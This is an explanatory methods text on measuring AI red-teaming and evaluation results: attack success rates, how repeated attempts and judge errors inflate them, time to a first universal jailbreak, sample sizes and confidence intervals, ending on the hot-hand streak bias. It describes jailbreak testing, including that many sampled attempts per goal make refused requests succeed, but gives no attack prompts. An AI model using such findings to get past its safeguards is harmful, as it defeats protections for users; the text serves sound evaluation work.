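Incident databases rarely record how much the systems were used, but red teams make the attacks themselves and can count them. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals they judge achieved within a stated number of attempts per goal. A goal is something the system should refuse to do, such as helping to build a phishing website. The rate depends on both the system and how the testers worked. If a system gives way on 30 of 100 goals in March and on 20 in September, it may have become safer, or the testers may have worked differently.

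### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Each rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on the goals, the conditions under which the attackers work and the definition of success. They consider a comparison meaningful when both the underlying probabilities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates are valid measurements of those probabilities.

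Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. The result wouldn't show which treatment was better, because the two quantities aren't comparable. If the trial compared three-year survival in both groups but missed many deaths in one of them, the quantities would be comparable but the measurements would be invalid. A larger sample would reduce random error but wouldn't fix either problem.

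*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists five things that an observed attack success rate depends on: the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. A change in any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Testers can therefore treat two results as a trend only if both tests used the same goals, number of attempts per goal, attacker skill and information, system configuration and judge for scoring success. They don't need this consistency if they only want to know whether a weakness exists, since one successful attack shows that it does.

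### Attempts per goal

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each of 392 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
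|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method's score came from drawing 392 responses per goal and submitting the most promising one to the judge, while the older method got a single response. The two rates estimate different things, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

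They also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They took 160 requests from another study, sent them unmodified to the model Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, any method that gets many attempts should have to beat plain repetition by a clear margin.

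The formula applies to one goal at a time, and putting an average rate into it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose attacks on one system always succeed for 20 of 100 goals and never for the other 80, while attacks on another succeed 20% of the time for every goal. Both systems score 20% with one attempt per goal. With 50 attempts per goal, the first still scores 20% and the second scores almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied a model's sampling settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for 49 responses rose considerably at settings that spread the chance of success over more requests.

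The number of attempts also determines whether a real improvement is visible. If a developer cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 1%, the attack success rate falls from 92% to 39% in a test with 50 attempts per goal. In a test with 392 attempts, it falls from nearly 100% to 98%, which most readers would take for no progress. It's therefore better to report the rate at several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for attackers that adapt over a conversation by plotting how often the model resists all n attempts, for different values of n.

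An analyst can also bring two rounds to the same number of attempts afterwards if the testers kept a full log. If n independent attempts at a goal produced c successes, the estimated chance that K attempts would include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n. Suppose the first round allowed 10 attempts per goal and the second allowed 50, of which two succeeded on a particular goal. The estimate for 10 attempts is 1 − (40 × 39)/(50 × 49), or 36%. The analyst averages these estimates over all goals and compares the result with the first round. If the attackers adjusted each attempt in light of the last, the attempts aren't interchangeable, and the analyst should count only the first 10. Extending the first round from 10 attempts to 50 isn't possible in either case, because ten failures can't distinguish a goal that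 never succeeds from one that succeeds 2% of the time.

### The set of goals

Changing the mix of goals changes the attack success rate even if the system responds to each goal as before. Suppose attacks succeed on 5% of hard goals and 90% of easy ones. A set with 80 hard and 20 easy goals gives a rate of 22%. If the team replaces 20 of the hard goals with easy ones before the next round, the rate rises to 39%.

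Some goals are easy because they aren't harmful. The 160 requests in the rerun were meant to violate providers' usage policies, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, might violate it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and treated them as a failure to enforce the policy.

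The way testers collect attack prompts can also favour one system. Suppose two systems are equally robust, and each fails on a random 10% of 1,000 prompts. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that worked on the older system and try them on the newer one, about ten will work. The newer system then looks ten times as robust because the prompts were selected for the older system's failures. The week after the worst week looks like an improvement for much the same reason.

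OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In the system card, OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to get past earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do worse. If the cyber prompts were written the same way, part of the gap reflects the choice of prompts. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. This helps to show that Astra didn't just learn to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models. A fairer comparison would use new attacks developed against each system with the same effort.

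### Attackers and system configuration

Inside information can make an attacker much faster. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's safeguards, the company gave it prototypes, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. Results from such a test aren't comparable with those of outsiders who had only the public product. If testers get deeper access in a later round, the system may appear to have become weaker.

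Skill is harder to hold fixed, because testers improve with practice and learn from one another. The best remedy is to have the current attackers attack the old system again. Suppose attacks succeeded on 20% of goals last year, and this year's attackers succeed on 25% against the new system and 35% against the old one. The new system is then more robust than the old one, and the rise from 20% to 25% came from better attackers.

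Testers also need to record which version of the model they attacked and which safeguards were on. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations for Astra target the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, so they measure a single layer of defence. OpenAI warns that its current figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It also says that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards.

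### Errors by the judge

A judge is whatever decides if a response counts as a success: a person, a list of refusal phrases or, very often, another language model. Judges make mistakes, and with one attempt per goal the average effect on the rate is

observed rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

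In the example that Chouldechova and colleagues give, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One system nevertheless scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

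The judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, and its overall accuracy does not show this.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found the same problem in practice when they gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One of the researchers had labelled every response by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look more dangerous, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

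The hand labels show where these gaps came from. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher hadn't counted as successes, and 32 of them seem to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. One person made the labels, and another annotator might have labeled some responses differently, but a refusal to help with a bomb isn't a successful attack under any reasonable definition.

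Even with the same judge, the attack success rate depends on the score a response needs to count as a success. One judge in the study scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, which both equal 0.5. Dividing by 0.60 makes the confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide, and uncertainty in the error rates widens it further.

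False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, a system with a true rate of 1% scores 3.9%. If its developer cuts the true rate to 0.1%, the score falls only to 3.1%, so a tenfold reduction looks like a drop of one fifth. Repeated attempts make this worse because the judge can err on each response. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe system will score 39% with 50 attempts per goal. The 83% in the rerun of unmodified requests may be somewhat too high for this reason.

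### A new judge between rounds

Teams have good reasons to replace a judge, since better models keep appearing and old judges have known faults, but a new judge can change the measured attack success rate even when the true rate stays the same. Suppose a system has a true rate of 50% in two rounds of testing. In the first, a judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 gives a measured rate of 46%. In the second, a new judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 gives 60%. With 500 separate goals in each round, the difference has a z of 4.4, well above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The significance test correctly detects a difference between the measured rates, but that difference comes entirely from the change of judge.

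A new judge can also hide a real improvement. If the true rate falls from 50% to 30%, the new judge gives a measured rate of 0.90 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.7, or 48%. The old judge gave 46% in the first round, so the system seems slightly worse. If the team saved the first round's responses, it can rescore them with the new judge, which gives 60%. The measured rate then falls 12 points, from 60% to 48%, and dividing that by TPR − FPR, or 0.60, recovers the true fall of 20 points.

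Rescoring works here because the new judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that error rates often differ between systems. They cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Teams should therefore check the judge against a small sample of hand-labelled responses from each system, and repeat the check when a new model writes in a noticeably different style.

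### Time to first success

Given enough attempts, the attack success rate may reach 100% for every system and no longer distinguish between them. Testers can instead measure how long they need for their first success. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, and it records how long its experts take to find one.

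When testers stop without success, their result is censored, which means we know only that success would take longer than the time they spent. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria. Such a result is much stronger evidence after 500 hours of work than after five, so the report needs to include the hours spent.

Leaving out the censored results, or treating them as successes, makes a system look weaker than it is. Suppose one tester succeeds after 4 hours, another succeeds after 10, and two stop at 20 hours without success. The average of the two successes is 7 hours, and counting 20 hours for each of the others raises it only to 13.5. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the correct estimate divides all the hours worked by the number of successes:

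(4 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 2 = 27 hours

With only two successes, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 220 hours.

Changing the time limit can create a false trend if the team averages only the successful attempts. Suppose a system takes 20 hours to break on average. If testers stop after 8 hours, those who succeed will have taken 3.7 hours on average. If they stop after 40 hours, that average rises to 13.7, so the system seems almost four times as hard to break. When the chance of success per hour isn't constant, the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical research, can estimate the share of attacks that would not yet have succeeded after each hour, while accounting for testers who stopped before succeeding.

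The unit of effort also has to stay the same. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. For Astra, it reported 200,000, but that figure covers only one measured part of the work and excludes the computation the attacking models used. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI tested Astra less, and neither can be converted into hours of expert time.

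### What a comparison of two models can support

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the most widely quoted figures on expert effort. The institute measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

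Two times are very little statistical evidence. If the chance of success per hour is constant for each system, the probability that the times for two equally robust systems differ by a factor of r or more, in either direction, is 2/(1 + r). For 7 hours against 10 minutes, r is 42 and the probability is 4.7%. The 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than this model assumes, which would make the evidence stronger. The institute also reports that the first system was broken using a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, though the factor of 40 is very uncertain.

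The comparison can't establish a general trend. The institute writes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse it measures. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an example from the institute's red team, which Davies leads. A jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. That 30-fold difference involves no change over time. A team that tested biological misuse one year and other harmful content the next could therefore report a sharp drop in safety even if no system had changed.

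In the latest figure from press reports on the institute's work, testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. Six hours is slightly less than the seven hours for biology, but the requests here concerned cyberattacks, so the figures don't show that safeguards got weaker. The six hours also apply only to the safeguards as tested. OpenAI then updated them, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

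To support a claim about a trend, the institute would need several systems from each period, a rule for choosing them that doesn't depend on the results, and more than one expert or team per system. The experts would need the same access and time limit throughout.

### A checklist for the next round

- Before testing, write down the goals, the attempts per goal, the time limit, the attackers' access, the system version and its active safeguards, and the definition of success. Record the judge's version, instructions and cutoff as well.
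- Rerun old systems with the new judge. If an old system is no longer available, rescore its saved responses, which corrects for the change of judge but not for better attackers.
- Keep a fixed reference set of goals, chosen without regard to which system they defeat. Keep it private, because a developer that trains on the set makes it useless for comparing versions. When goals need replacing, run the old and new sets side by side for one round.
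- Have people label a sample of responses from every system, including some that the judge counted as failures. Without those, the team can't estimate how many successes the judge misses.
- Log every attempt, including the failed ones, with the full response, the judge's raw score and the time spent. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

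## How many trials a change in failure rate requires

Two rounds of testing can match in every detail and still be too small to show whether a system changed. With 50 trials a week, a test had only a 56% chance of detecting that an agent's failure rate had doubled from 10% to 20%. A team can calculate before it starts how many trials would be enough. It has to fix that number in advance, because an ordinary confidence interval can lose its guarantee when the results decide when to stop, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. (Methods for stopping early come later, as does the amount of data needed to detect dependence.)

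### When nothing has failed

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. So 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, a team needs 29 clean trials to put the limit below 10%, 299 to put it below 1% and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. The limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end and raises the limit to about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 clean trials.

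A system can meet a 1% target and still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.07%. Allowing one failure requires 473 trials for the same 1% limit, and allowing two requires 628. The team should choose between these plans before testing, since adding trials after a failure gives the system a second chance to pass.

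Trials without failures are much better evidence that a failure rate is low than that it has fallen. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts and asks whether a developer has halved the rate of harmful answers. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely under the lower one, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is weak evidence.

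The number of trials, n, should count only independent trials. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an automated evaluator raised no false signals on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Counting each component separately in every operating regime gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and uses the count of 54 only as description. This is the right choice because results for the same component in different regimes are unlikely to be independent.

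### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose the old version of a system fails with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, and a team runs each version n times. The observed share of failures in each group has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The difference between the two shares therefore has a standard deviation of √(V/n), where

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If the true difference, d = p₂ − p₁, were exactly at this cutoff, the observed difference would fall short of it half the time, and the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the cutoff, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So d must equal 2.80 standard deviations, and solving for n gives

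n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d² = 7.85 × V / d²

For a rise from 10% to 15%, V is 0.09 + 0.1275, or 0.2175, and d² is 0.0025, so each group needs 683 trials. The formula gives these sizes for other pairs of rates:

| Failure rates | Trials per group | Expected failures in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 154 and 193 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 68 and 102 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 20 and 39 |
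| 5% and 10% | 432 | 22 and 43 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,508 | 24 and 47 |

Some versions of the formula use the average of the two rates to set the cutoff, which adds two or three trials per group. Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more trials.

The last column shows why rare failures take so many trials to study. Detecting a doubling in the failure rate takes roughly 20 to 24 failures from the old version and twice as many from the new one, whatever the starting rate, so the team has to keep running trials until it has seen enough failures. A safety team studying a failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand will rarely be able to do enough ordinary runs. It can instead replay scenarios that make the failure more common, as with single incidents.

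Old trials can reduce the number of new trials needed. If the team already has 1,000 comparable trials of the old version, 136 trials of the new one are enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, instead of 197. An unreliable judge increases the number needed, often by more than people expect. The judge in the earlier example, which detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successful, turns true attack success rates of 10% and 15% into measured rates of 36% and 39%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, and the required size rises from 683 to about 4,100 trials per group.

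### Testing both versions on the same items

Much of the variation in a test comes from some items being harder than others. If both versions attempt the same items, most of that variation cancels out.

Suppose two versions each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Both fail on 8 tasks, only the old version fails on 2, and only the new version fails on 9, so the failure rates are 10% and 17%. A test that treats the two groups as unrelated gives a p-value of 0.15. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 11 discordant tasks, meaning those on which the outcomes differ. If the versions were equally reliable, either one would be equally likely to be the version that failed on each of these tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would have a probability of 6.5%. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, but it is stronger evidence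 of a difference than the unpaired result.

The sample-size formula for paired data has the same form:

n = 7.85 × D / d²

Here n is the number of shared items and D is the share of items on which the outcomes differ. For failure rates of 10% and 15%, D would be 22% if the outcomes were unrelated, and the team would need about 690 items, which is no saving. If the versions mostly fail on the same items and D is 9%, the team needs 283 items. The saving is limited because two versions whose failure rates differ by one point must have different outcomes on at least 1% of items. The formula therefore gives a minimum of 785 items for rates of 1% and 2%.

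*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of language models and found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. At the median, the three standard cases of 385, 683 and 2,316 would fall to about 180, 320 and 1,080. The median matches the theoretical factor of 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same item. Two versions of one system will often be more alike than two unrelated models, so pairing them may save more.

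A test set large enough for one comparison can be too small for another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, found that a 3.0-point gain from one technique was better evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of items. The technique with the smaller gain changed far fewer answers, so its measured gain was less noisy.

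Small benchmarks often can't distinguish between the systems they rank. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, and its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. The smallest difference it can reliably detect between these systems at the 1% significance level is 3.6 points, but the largest measured gap is 2.8. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do, compares systems on 45 paired scenarios. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 18.5 points if 10 scenarios are discordant, meaning the two systems get different results, and 42.4 points if all 45 are. With five or fewer discordant scenarios, the exact version of McNemar's test can't reach the 5% significance level, since even a 5-to-0 split has a p-value of 6.25%.

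### Repeated samples of the same prompt

Teams often sample each prompt several times because writing a new prompt takes more work than rerunning an old one. If some prompts are harder than others, ten samples of one prompt contain less information than one sample of each of ten prompts.

Let m be the number of samples per prompt and ρ the correlation between two outcomes on the same prompt. If ρ is 0, the samples are as good as independent, and if it is 1, every sample of a prompt has the same outcome. Each outcome then contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the other m − 1 outcomes on that prompt, so the variance of the overall failure rate is larger than for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

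design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

One hundred prompts sampled ten times each, with ρ = 0.5, have a design effect of 5.5. The 1,000 trials therefore provide as much information as 1,000/5.5, or about 180, independent trials. More samples per prompt would add little, because 100 prompts can never provide more information than 100/0.5, or 200, independent trials.

To plan a test, the team multiplies the number of independent trials needed by the design effect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take 683 × 5.5, or about 3,760 trials per group, which is 376 prompts sampled ten times each. With one sample per prompt, it would take more prompts (683 per group) but far fewer trials.

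The correlation varies widely. In the *cua-speedrun* results on desktop tasks, ρ was about 0.93, so the 250 attempts gave about as much information as 53 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a ρ of 0.74 for maths problems that share a template and 0.037 for software tasks from the same code repository. Drawing 100 maths problems from 10 templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 points. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score only about half the time. Multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect raised this to 93%.

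A team can estimate ρ from earlier results. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems predicted a typical new system's loss of precision nearly as well as results from ten. For the maths problems, where no such results existed, a pilot needed at least 15 source questions. The simple design effect understated the increase in the standard deviation by 13% to 21%, because the comparison sample used a large share of the available templates. Qiu's more detailed formula corrects for this.

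Researchers disagree about what to do when there are few groups of related trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the evaluation's own data. On one reading benchmark with several questions per passage, these errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that intervals based on clustered standard errors are still too narrow in small evaluations, and recommends a Bayesian model of the groups. Qiu prefers to use a value of ρ from earlier data. When all the tasks came from a single repository, intervals made by resampling whole repositories never contained the true score, because there were no other repositories to sample. When an evaluation has few groups, outside data is safer, provided the earlier systems resemble the new one.

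All this assumes that the prompts represent a larger population of similar prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a team only wants to know how a system performs on its 100 chosen prompts, differences between prompts no longer add error. The same 1,000 trials then give as much precision as 1,000/(1 − 0.5), or 2,000, independent trials. It is therefore much easier to show that a new version behaves differently on a fixed reference set than that it is worse in general.

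### More questions or more answers

Miller's sample-size formula covers paired questions and repeated answers together:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / d²

Here n is the number of questions, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. For the two models, σ₁² and σ₂² are the average noise in a single answer, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers per question.

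In Miller's example, the aim is to detect a three-point difference between two models whose success probabilities are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Assuming no noise in single answers, Miller calculates that this requires 969 questions and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. However, the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². A correlation of 0.5 gives 1/6 − 2/24, or 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions.

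For pass-or-fail trials, both figures are far too low. Using one answer per question adds noise of 1/6 per model, which raises the requirement to about 3,630 questions. Using ten answers per question lowers it to about 1,020 questions, but each model must then produce over 10,000 answers. New questions are therefore more useful than repeated answers when the number of runs is fixed, but repeated answers help when questions are limited.

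### Waiting for enough incidents

For incident counts, the team can't order more trials and has to wait. Suppose the baseline period has an expected count of λ, the follow-up period is equally long, and the rate has changed by a factor R. The expected difference between the counts is (R − 1)λ, and its variance is (1 + R)λ if the counts are Poisson. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard deviations, as before, gives

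λ = 7.85 × (1 + R) / (R − 1)²

For a 50% rise, R is 1.5 and λ is about 78. At five incidents a month, that requires 16 months of data before the change and 16 after.

| Change in the rate | Incidents needed in the baseline period | Months on each side at 5 a month | Months on each side at 30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% rise | 283 | 57 | 10 |
| 50% rise | 78 | 16 | 3 |
| Doubling | 24 | 5 | 1 |
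| Halving | 47 | 10 | 2 |

Showing that a safety measure halved the rate takes twice as long as showing that the rate doubled, because a lower rate produces fewer incidents to count.

A longer baseline shortens the wait, but even a team that knew the old rate exactly would need seven or eight months of follow-up to detect a 50% rise from five incidents a month. Overdispersion lengthens the wait in proportion to the variance, so if the variance is four times the Poisson value, the 16 months become 63. By then the AI systems behind the incidents will probably have changed several times. For a category with only a few incidents a month, a public database is therefore a poor way to detect a rise smaller than a doubling soon enough to act on it.

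It's also a mistake to plan for a result that would be barely significant, like the earlier counts of 40 and 60. If those are the expected counts, the power is only 52%.

### Intervals for small evaluations

After the test, the team has to report how uncertain the result is. The textbook interval for a failure rate, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of failures. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. With few trials or rare failures, the approximation breaks down. For 2 failures in 50 trials, the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, and a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures, it has zero width, as if 50 clean trials had proved that the system never fails.

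Wilson's interval avoids both problems:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 2 failures in 50 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is slightly wider, from 0.5% to 13.7%.

Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem and considers bootstrapping (resampling the data many times to see how much the result varies) mostly unnecessary. Bowyer and colleagues object that many new evaluations have only tens or hundreds of items. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They accept that the method works when its assumptions hold, but see no reason to rely on it because the alternatives are as easy to use and do no worse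 in large samples. The choice of method makes little difference in large samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with an accuracy of 88%, where the Wald interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods on samples of up to 100, with true rates from 2% to 98%. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true rate, on average and in the worst case:

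| Method | Average | Worst case | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Basic bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 21 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. They tested the Bayesian interval mainly on true rates drawn from the same uniform distribution, which favors it. Arawjo's range includes more extreme rates, where the Bayesian interval can miss the true rate. For example, if the true failure rate is 2% and one of ten trials fails, the Bayesian interval starts at 2.3% and excludes the true rate, while Wilson's starts at 1.8% and includes it. Wilson's is the better default for rare failures. Clopper–Pearson is preferable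 when the team needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, as in a safety claim.

The disagreement is sharper for paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two systems. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts before calculating the difference. The Bonett–Price interval had worst-case coverage of 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and produced half as many false alarms. But the Bayesian method detected real differences more often (24.4% against 20.4%), and its average false-alarm rate, 2.3%, was also well below 5%. It can also give the probability that one system is better than the other, which many readers want. Arawjo warns that the Bayesian method's performance deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

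For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The standard exact test is very conservative, so it detects fewer real differences. For the 9-to-2 split in the earlier example, the mid-p value is 3.9% instead of 6.5%, and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 13.7 points. Both are just significant at the 5% level, but the exact test's result is not, so a team should choose its test before it sees the data.

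None of these intervals corrects for repeated samples of the same prompt. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson's. A simple correction is to use the equivalent number of independent trials as n in Wilson's formula. If a system fails 100 of 1,000 trials, the ordinary interval runs from 8.3% to 12.0%. If those trials are 100 prompts sampled ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same prompt, n should be 182, and the interval runs from 6.4% to 15.2%.

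## The bias in measuring what follows a streak

A team that has estimated how often a system fails may also want to know whether one failure makes the next more likely. The obvious check is to find every trial that came right after a streak of failures and calculate what share of those trials failed. Even if the trials are independent, this share is lower on average than the overall failure rate, sometimes by a lot. Experts on the hot hand missed this bias for three decades.

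### Twenty-six basketball players

Nearly all basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the hot hand. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this belief in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). They studied professional games, but defenders there guard a player who seems hot more closely, so their main evidence came from a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Nearly all the players took 100 shots, each player from a distance at which they were expected to make about half, and changed position after every shot.

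For each player, the researchers compared the share of hits right after three hits in a row with the share right after three misses in a row. The averages were 49% and 45%, a gap well within chance (t-test, p = 0.49), and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Textbooks and popular books repeated this for years as a prime example of how people see patterns in noise.

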